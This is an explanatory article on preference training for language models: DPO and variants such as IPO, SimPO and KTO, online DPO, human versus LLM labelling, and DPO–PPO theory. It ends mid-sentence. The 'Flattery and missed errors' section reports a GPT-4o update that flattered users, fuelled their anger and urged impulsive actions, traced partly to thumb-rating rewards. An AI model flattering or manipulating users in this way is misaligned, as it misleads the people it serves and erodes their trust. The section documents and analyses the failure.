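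In practice the learning rate matters as well. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compares two runs on UltraFeedback, one with twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their loss curves were nearly indistinguishable, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed substantially. This can happen because a run with half the β needs twice the log-ratio gap to reach the same margin. A developer therefore can't judge drift from the loss curve and has to measure it separately.

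Lambert's version of the loss takes only four lines of code once the log-probabilities are available. Because the answers and the reference model never change, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload that model. Lambert says this cuts peak memory by about half.

Developers still need a suitable reference model. The standard procedure is to sample both answers from the SFT model, have people label them, and use the same SFT model as the reference. With a public dataset, the model that generated the answers may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that model as the reference, so that the dataset's answers are at least fairly likely under it.

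### The original evidence

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat PPO runs that trained on the true reward, which suggests that those runs fell short because of poor optimisation, not reward model error.

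On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges comparing the two directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. Both margins are modest, and β had barely been tuned. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone gave no significant improvement over the SFT model, so the rejected answers accounted for much of DPO's improvement.

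The dialogue test has no usable PPO result because the team couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat an untuned base model. Instead, they compared DPO with drawing 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well. The PPO failure supports the claim that PPO is hard to reproduce, but it also means the paper never compared DPO with a well-tuned PPO run on dialogue. Xu and colleagues' suspicion that academics were running PPO badly applies here.

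### Variants and the faults they address

Many later methods keep the idea of training directly on preferences and change the loss.

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) deals with near-certain labels. If labellers always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% preference only with an infinite gap between rewards. DPO's gradient then keeps widening the gap, more and more slowly but without a stopping point. This is a common situation, because most datasets hold a single label for each pair and every pair therefore looks unanimous. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the result as overfitting. IPO replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared one:

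loss = (log-ratio gap − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5. The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 already has that gap, so its IPO loss is zero and training doesn't widen the gap further, while DPO would still push it wider with a weight of 0.38. If the gap grew to 8, IPO would shrink it back toward 5. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward behind this loss, which is the probability that people prefer an answer to one drawn from the reference model. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the reward is finite even when the labels are unanimous.

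Hu and colleagues also identify a fault that IPO doesn't fix. When the reference model already answers a prompt ideally, DPO and IPO can still lower their loss by moving the policy away from it. The paper proves that a policy trained with either loss can't improve on prompts where the reference model is weak without getting worse on those it answers ideally. Hu and colleagues propose a rival method, so they have an interest in this result. The closed-form solution to the shared objective behaves similarly, since it multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β) on both kinds of prompt, so the criticism applies to that objective as much as to DPO.

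**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) removes the reference model. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, explain why this requires a correction for length. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected answer has 50 tokens with an average of −1. The totals are −80 and −50, so the rejected answer looks far better even though the policy finds the chosen one more natural token by token. In DPO, subtracting the reference model's totals removes most of this effect. SimPO instead uses the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, as the reward. It also requires the chosen answer to win by a target margin γ:

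loss = −log σ(β · average for chosen − β · average for rejected − γ)

At β = 2, the rewards in the example are −1.6 and −2, a gap of 0.4. If γ is 1, the sigmoid's input is −0.6 and the gradient weight is 0.65. Training therefore treats the pair as wrongly ranked until the gap exceeds 1.

SimPO saves memory, though a DPO developer can get much the same saving by storing the reference log-probabilities in advance. SimPO also removes the explicit anchor to the starting model and adds a second setting, γ, to tune alongside β. When Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs with small reward gaps, the win rate was 49% at γ = 1 but 3% at γ = 6. On pairs with large gaps, where they used a β of 10 instead of 2, the same change in γ made almost no difference. The drop to 3% is hard to dismiss, even though Fan and colleagues had reason to look for this sensitivity because their own method replaces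 both settings with one.

**Length-normalised DPO** keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. Without the division, a 200-token answer reaches a log-ratio of 2 if each token's log-probability rises by 0.01 on average, while a 20-token answer needs an average rise of 0.1. Lambert notes that Liquid AI used this version for its LFM2 models.

**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) does not require pairs. Many products collect only single verdicts, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Z(x) does not cancel when there is only one answer, so KTO measures each implicit reward against a reference point. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, and KTO's loss function treats gains and losses asymmetrically. Developers can also weight good and bad answers differently, which should help when one kind of verdict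 is rare. According to *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), though, KTO's own evaluation used equal weights.

A preference pair without ratings also doesn't show how good its answers are. Both may be excellent or both poor, and Viano and colleagues point out that DPO treats these cases alike. Their variant subtracts a scaled rating gap from the margin, which makes the policy separate clearly unequal answers further. Averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, its win rate against the reference model was higher than that of DPO, IPO or SimPO. But the method needs ratings, which in datasets such as UltraFeedback come from a language model, so the developer avoids training a reward model by relying on another scorer.

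### Do the variants beat plain DPO?

Independent comparisons of variants are less favourable than the papers that introduce them, which usually report that the new method wins. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) tested eight methods starting from the same SFT models and tuned each over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight beat the dataset's own summaries between 90% and 93% of the time, and the eighth did so 87% of the time.

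The differences were larger for Llama 3.1 8B trained on general instructions. The four methods that compare the two answers in a pair (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts graded by an LLM. The four that separately raise the score of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. SFT alone scored 2.6%. DPO scored lowest in the first group, but its uncertainty of about two points covers most of that group's range. Mistral 7B showed the same split.

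Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that methods scoring answers one at a time keep pushing scores up and down on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which uses capacity that harder pairs need. KTO wasn't in the test, but it also works this way. If the explanation is right, a developer who has real preference pairs should probably not split them into single answers to use KTO.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges preference training into SFT to save a stage. In its original form, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with an LLM judge. It scored 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%, when it followed a separate SFT stage and the SFT term was removed from its loss.

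*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 variants by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B five times with each method. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. A separate comparison of fewer methods at several model sizes produced a different ranking of methods.

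| Training | GSM8K accuracy, 1.5B model | GSM8K accuracy, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO went from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, partly because the 7B model trained with it formatted its answers more reliably. Its poor result at 1.5B may also reflect its settings. Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, whereas Fan and colleagues used a β of 2 or 10. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.2 in average log-probability adds only 0.02 to a margin that has to reach 0.5. Almost every pair then gets a weight near 0.62, so SimPO can no longer concentrate on wrongly ranked pairs.

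The evidence that no variant wins is also limited. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, yet the difference was not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain. Li discovered a bug that kept the order of the training data the same across supposedly different runs, and for 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with the same loss. Results on school mathematics are a poor guide to how well a method teaches tone or tact. On harder mathematics problems, the five methods he compared, including SFT, finished within 0.54 points of one another.

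The studies give little reason to prefer a variant over well-tuned DPO by default, though IPO or KTO may still suit a particular dataset. Lambert judges that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

### Fresh samples bring back the scorer

The answers in a fixed dataset grow less typical of the policy as DPO training proceeds, so developers often sample new ones and label them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the options by s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. The value of s is infinite for offline DPO, 1 for online DPO, and 5, 10 or 100 in the paper's semi-online runs. Iterative DPO refreshes less often than the semi-online runs because it trains on the whole dataset before it generates new answers with the resulting model, then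 repeats.

A round of their training works as follows:

1. The current copy of the policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them. For ordinary chat prompts the team used Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the usual DPO loss.

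For mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, there is no pair, so training skips the prompt.

DPO was appealing because it needed neither a scorer nor sampling, but online DPO needs both. It requires training or borrowing a reward model, or paying for a judge to compare answers throughout the run, and any errors in those labels feed into the next round. Lanchantin and colleagues saw this on chat prompts, where the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored long answers higher and the policy's answers grew longer as training went on. They had to correct for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

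Training also loses some of its stability. The team reports that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that they reduced this by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits its step size when gradients are tiny. On chat prompts, refreshing only every 100 updates was too unstable to use with their settings. On mathematics, answers could collapse to very short lengths when the team kept the reference model fixed instead of updating it along with the model that wrote the answers.

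Online DPO is still a simpler optimiser. It has no value model and doesn't estimate advantages, and each training step uses two answers per prompt, where GRPO uses a whole group. The scorer only has to rank answers, so a judge that compares pairs is enough. Semi-online training also makes sampling easier to parallelise, because the policy copy that generates answers stays the same between refreshes and many machines can generate all the answers for that interval at once. Lanchantin and colleagues found that semi-online DPO performed about as well as fully online DPO, and that both did much better than offline DPO.

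## The case for human labels and the case for LLM labels

Every method described so far needs a person or a model to judge which of two answers is better. The argument for asking people is that preference training aims to capture what people want, so an LLM's label is at best a good prediction of a person's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalizes this by defining an LLM judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from a human evaluator's.

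The argument for LLM labels is that human labels show only the choices of particular labellers, not what people want in general. These labellers get tired, miss mistakes and disagree with one another. Song notes that human agreement is often too low on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what a reward model can learn.

### How people label a pair

NVIDIA collected a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs of answers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 openly available models wrote the answers. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency for languages other than English. The guidelines required programmers to check comments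 and coding style as well as correctness. Labellers could search the web but could not use an LLM.

Three to five people judged each pair independently. They picked a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two to justify it. They could also declare both answers invalid. The team dropped every pair that anyone had declared invalid, and kept the three scores that agreed most closely on each remaining pair. If those three differed by more than 2 points, the team dropped that pair too. The final label is the average of the three scores, rounded to a whole number.

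Suppose five labellers give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2. The three closest scores, −2, −2 and −1, average −1.67, so the label becomes −2, meaning the first answer is "better". The label does not record that two of the five labellers preferred the second answer.

The usual measure of agreement between labellers is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Its kappa is 0.89, which is very high, but this was calculated after the team removed outlying scores and the pairs labellers disagreed on most.

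Agreement is much lower when annotations aren't filtered. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the series, reports 0.706 for helpfulness scores after the vendor had reviewed each annotation at least twice and removed unreliable labellers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses all the individual annotations, including those left out of the release, and reports a kappa of 0.389. This kappa is for differences between two answers' scores, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.706, but the drop is large. The same paper reports 0.268 for MultiPref, another human-labelled dataset.

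The labels also depend on which vendor manages the labellers. Scale AI's labellers mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's tended to choose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its labellers to be decisive, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. The recorded strength of a preference may therefore partly reflect the vendor as well as the difference between the answers.

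Some teams ask labellers for more than a single overall verdict. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), labellers first use reference notes to score each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the two answers. An appealing answer must therefore still pass a factual check.

Human labelling is expensive. An average pair in HelpSteer3-Preference has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of 1,700 characters each, so a labeller must read roughly 1,000 words before any fact-checking. With three labellers per pair, the finished dataset required at least 121,000 such readings.

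Paying human labellers buys some accountability. A developer can ask them for reasons, check those reasons against a source and dismiss careless labellers. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, despite having the strongest LLMs. This is decent evidence that LLM labels had not replaced expert labels, although annotation includes work other than comparing answers.

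### How a language model labels a pair

An LLM judge works from a written prompt. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) prints its prompts in full. Each gives the task, the criteria, sometimes a few worked examples, and the two answers. For dialogue, the criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with a sentence on each. For summaries, there are six criteria in decreasing order of weight, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The judge writes a short rationale and then names the better answer, even if the two seem equal.

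LLM judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so careful teams run each comparison twice with the order swapped. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, did this for 12,249 pairs, which took 24,498 judgements from each judge. If a judge picks the first answer both times, its choices don't show which answer is better, and a developer can discard the pair or call it a tie.

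A judge can also score each answer separately against a rubric. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which builds a benchmark for reward models, combines the two approaches:

1. A panel of several LLMs scores each candidate from 1 to 5, using a rubric for that type of task. None of the judges also wrote candidates.
2. The team combines the scores and forms pairs, some with a gap of only 1 point in the median score and others with a gap of 2 or more.
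3. Another judge compares the two candidates directly, and the team drops the pair if the verdict contradicts the scores.
4. Two people label a sample of the pairs as a check.

One advantage of LLM judges is consistency. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that three other LLMs re-annotated 2,400 answers from the original judge's set. When the preference pairs were rebuilt from the new annotations, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and 1.2% reversed. This agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since models trained on similar data can share mistakes.

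LLM judges are also cheap and fast. Each label takes one or two model calls, so a developer can label new answers during training. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed their policy's answers as often as every five updates in semi-online DPO, and a human team probably couldn't keep up with that.

The third attraction of LLM labels is that the criteria are written in a prompt anyone can read. A developer who wants shorter summaries can edit one line of the prompt and relabel the whole dataset overnight. Human labellers have written guidelines too, but changing those means paying thousands of people to start again. Still, the prompt controls an LLM judge only loosely. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction to counter their judges' bias toward long answers, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

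### From Constitutional AI to UltraFeedback

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, popularised the use of written principles to guide preference labels. The model also criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles. The aim was to obtain harmlessness labels without people, though people still supplied the helpfulness labels. RLAIF, published by a Google team in 2023, is simpler. As Song describes it, an off-the-shelf LLM compares the answers, and these comparisons are then used for reinforcement learning. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) went further by having the policy judge its own answers.

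UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, brought LLM labels into wide use among open developers. GPT-4 scored answers from many models on aspects such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and gave each answer an overall score. A developer can pick the chosen answer by averaging the aspect scores or by using the overall score. If one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness and another scores 4 for both, the second has the higher average, but the overall score might be swayed by how helpful the first looks.

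Wang and colleagues see UltraFeedback as one of two responses to the poor quality of early human-labeled datasets. Those datasets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, compared answers from weak models and often relied on crowd workers or volunteers with little quality control. UltraFeedback replaced human labelers with GPT-4, while NVIDIA kept them for its HelpSteer series but trained and tested them first.

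Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of its labels. They report that it scores 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better answer, well behind reward models trained on good human data. They also argue that RewardBench has flaws and that GPT-4 itself determined some of the benchmark's correct answers, which makes the score less reliable. In addition, OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data that GPT-4 labelled.

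### Fourteen datasets and one model

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind, training Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 datasets and testing the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table gives a selection. Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

| Dataset | Labeller | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all six |
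|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
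| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Training on Chatbot Arena votes, which are real human preferences collected at scale from volunteers, improved instruction following by more than 6 points but cut the safety score by 24 points with the 2023 data and 34 with the 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. A milder explanation is that people who type risky requests usually want them answered and vote accordingly.

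UltraFeedback's lead may not be due to its LLM labels, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size. Size alone explains a good deal of the lead. When Ivison and colleagues trained on subsets of about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, each limited to one source of prompts or one tier of answers, the average scores fell to between 57.3 and 58.6. HelpSteer, with human labels and slightly fewer pairs, scored 58.0. The subsets were narrower than a random sample would be, which may have lowered their scores. But size doesn't explain the whole lead, since HH-RLHF had more than twice as many pairs as UltraFeedback and still scored 2.9 points lower.

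HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both score separate aspects of each response and average the scores. HelpSteer nearly matched HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth of the data. Within UltraFeedback, with all else equal, averaging the aspect scores added 0.7 points over using the overall score. A developer could get this benefit with human or LLM labellers.

The tests may slightly favour GPT-4's labels, because GPT-4 is also the default judge for two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. Instruction following accounts for about two-fifths of UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF.

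### The same pairs with different labels

A fair test would keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only the labels. The two AlpacaFarm sets in Ivison and colleagues' comparison come closest to this, but one is twice the size of the other, and training on either changed the model's score by no more than a point.

*RLTHF* ran a cleaner test. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, using GPT-4o labels in one run and human labels in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's.

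| Labels | Win rate over SFT, HH-RLHF | Win rate over SFT, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The paper's main results use the corrected labels. The team trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped those that conflicted with its scores, which were 25% of the labels on HH-RLHF and 20% on the summaries. GPT-4o's labels gave win rates 1.8 points lower than the original human labels on dialogue and 0.2 points lower on summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the difference on summaries is negligible and the dialogue result is weak evidence of a difference at best.

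On dialogue, cleaning the human labels with a reward model made a bigger difference than replacing them with GPT-4o's. The reward model was trained only on the same labellers' choices, but it smoothed out their inconsistencies, and the policy learned more from the result. This supports the argument that a single human label is a noisy record of what people prefer. It doesn't support replacing human labels with GPT-4o's, which gave the lowest score on both tasks. The evidence comes from one small model and an LLM evaluator, so it is a weak basis for a general rule, but it suggests that quality control matters more than whether the labels come from people or a strong LLM judge.

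### Flattery and missed errors

Human labels have a well-known bias toward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because people like agreement and praise. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023) found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began a full rollback on 28 April.

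OpenAI's early assessment attributed the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

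The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial had gone well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

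Hired labellers may be less prone to this fault than users are, because they have little reason to enjoy praise aimed at a stranger. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives some support for this. It used an LLM to classify the reasons its labellers wrote, and only 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy, while 5.9% mentioned style. However, the guidelines had told labellers to concentrate on substance, so they had reason not to admit that flattery or polish had influenced them.

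Labellers also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which labellers had disagreed and found that errors or made-up facts played a part in 14% of the cases from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. One labeller may overlook an error that another notices, or both may notice it but disagree about how serious it is. These figures don't include errors that every labeller overlooked, because those cause no disagreement. Experts help catch errors, which is why NVIDIA required degrees and work experience.

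### What pooling hides

Labellers disagree mostly for reasons other than error. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if its labellers preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly about it. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets, followed in HelpSteer2 by formatting. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In MultiPref, 20% of the divided pairs involved two different ways of refusing a request.

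Developers usually combine labels by taking the majority's choice or an average, which removes any sign of disagreement from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its predicted scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 on average when labellers agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When labellers were strongly divided, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

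Training on every individual label doesn't fully solve the problem, even in theory. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. A perfect Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By the closed-form solution, the best policy at β = 1 is 1.5 times as likely to write A as B, which matches the split among people. At β = 0.1 it is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to write A. The policy then rarely writes the minority's answer, even though every label was accurate and the optimiser maximised the objective exactly. A reward gap of 0.41 could also mean that everyone slightly prefers A, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases.

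In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note on the same update, OpenAI concedes that one default personality can't capture every preference of 500 million weekly users. Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. These models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The developer still has to decide what the policy should do with a divided pair. It could, for example, ask the user a question, or give a short answer and offer a longer one.

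Disagreement between people is harder to notice with an LLM judge. If several people label a pair and the developer keeps every label, the labels show any disagreement. A single LLM judge returns only one verdict, and Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

If judges do well on easy pairs and people are expensive, a developer can let the judge label most of the data and save the people for the rest. The difficulty is finding the hard pairs without labelling everything first. *RLTHF* does it with a reward model:

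1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels, then subtracts the reward of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so it stands. A large negative gap suggests that GPT-4o made a mistake, and the team flips the label without asking anyone.
4. People label a batch of pairs with less extreme negative gaps, where the reward model leans against GPT-4o.
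5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats.

The team ran this on a quarter of the data and used the last reward model to relabel everything. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. DPO on the relabelled data won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs. On summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 59.8%. When the team ran the loop without human labels, accuracy stayed at about 75%, so the improvement depended on those labels.

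The experiment probably overstates how well the method works, because no people took part in it. When the procedure called for a human label, the team looked one up in a set that a reward model had already corrected. Almost by construction, those labels follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. Real labellers would often disagree on the hardest 6% of pairs, and some of those pairs would have no right answer.

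*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses only human labels and saves money by collecting fewer of them. Extra answers are cheap to generate, so the developer generates many for each prompt and pays people to compare only the most informative pairs. Ten answers to a prompt give 45 possible pairs, and labelling a few well-chosen ones may improve the policy nearly as much as labelling all of them.

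People can also supply guidance that a judge then applies to new answers. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), several annotators compared two reference answers to each prompt and noted which private details each answer leaked and which necessary ones it left out. During training, an LLM judge uses these notes to compare pairs of new answers from the policy, scoring each pair from −2 to +2. An answer's reward is its average margin over the others in its group. People only need to annotate each prompt once, but the judge can't use this method on prompts without notes. *PrivacyAlign* therefore also trains a generative reward model on the notes, which can score answers to prompts that nobody has annotated.

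## Whether DPO and PPO aim at the same policy

Theorists disagree about whether DPO and PPO end at the same policy. DPO's loss comes from the exact solution to the objective it shares with PPO, which suggests that the two methods should reach the same policy and differ only in the computing resources they need. In most of the theoretical work, "PPO" stands for any method that fits a reward model and then finds the best policy for it, so the results don't depend on PPO's clip or value model.

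### When the two routes meet

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and PPO reach the same optimum if three conditions hold. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same rewards, training must find the exact optimum at every stage, and the network must be able to represent the policy that minimises DPO's loss.

Let r̂ be the reward model with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. If the policy can express the same functions as the reward model, some policy has r̂ as its implicit reward. That policy also has the lowest DPO loss, because the two losses are the same formula. It is also the policy PPO aims for, since the best policy for r̂ is π_ref · exp(r̂/β) / Z. This result holds for any number of preference pairs, even if they include few of the possible answers.

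Swamy and colleagues add an argument from information theory. By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model's scores depend on human preferences only through the labelled pairs, so its labels for fresh answers contain no new information about what people want. Spending computation to sample those answers should therefore bring no benefit.

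In practice, methods with a reward model and fresh samples usually do better than offline DPO, so at least one of the conditions under which DPO and PPO would reach the same policy must fail. Researchers disagree mainly about which conditions fail.

### An answer the data never mention

Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible answers and a single labelled pair, in which answer 1 beats answer 2.

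| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let a and b be the policy's probabilities for answers 1 and 2. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves a DPO loss of log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not, wherever the remaining probability goes. A policy that writes answer 1 10% of the time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time therefore has zero loss. PPO can't produce this policy, because its best policy only rescales the reference probabilities, so the third answer's probability stays at zero. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 states that, in general, every policy that PPO can reach from a dataset also minimises DPO's loss, but DPO's loss has other minimisers that PPO can't reach.

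This seems to contradict the equivalence result only because the reference policy gives answer 3 zero probability. Computing that answer's implicit reward requires dividing by this probability, so the policy and the reward model no longer express the same functions. Real language models give every answer some probability, however small, so this division by zero does not arise.

If the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead, the KL penalty for writing answer 3 would be finite. At β = 0.1, PPO would then also arrive at probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 if the reward model scored answer 3 higher than answer 1 by 0.61 and answer 2 far lower. The data don't rule this out, because answer 3 isn't in the reward model's training data either. If the reference probability of answer 3 were 10^−20, the reward model would have to wrongly score it about 4.8 higher than answer 1. The KL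 penalty thus protects PPO well against text the reference model would almost never write, but less well against plausible answers that nobody labelled.

The example shows that a bad minimum exists, but not that training leads there. If each answer had its own adjustable score, DPO's gradient would raise the score of answer 1, lower that of answer 2 and leave that of answer 3 unchanged. But in a neural network the answers share parameters, so training on one pair can change the probabilities of other answers.

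Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, using eight prompts, eight possible answers and preference pairs that covered only some of the combinations. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unseen answers too high a reward, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low under PPO. The problem can therefore also occur when the reference probability is above zero, though a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 is much smaller than one from 0 to 0.9.

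Work on data coverage, meaning how well the labelled answers represent those the policy might write, generalises the point. According to Swamy and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and IPO need stronger coverage than methods that sample from the policy, because without it they can't keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset.

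*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) states the condition in its global form, which requires that no policy the network can represent makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does. If the network can put nearly all its probability on any single answer, C has to be about as large as the number of possible answers, which is enormous even for short texts. A guarantee that depends on a C this large is of little use, but DPO can still work well without one.

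### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so it can't set every probability independently. Gopalan and colleagues show how this can mislead DPO even with unlimited, clean data. The implicit rewards a policy can express are a small subset of all possible reward functions. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO picks the implicit reward r that minimises

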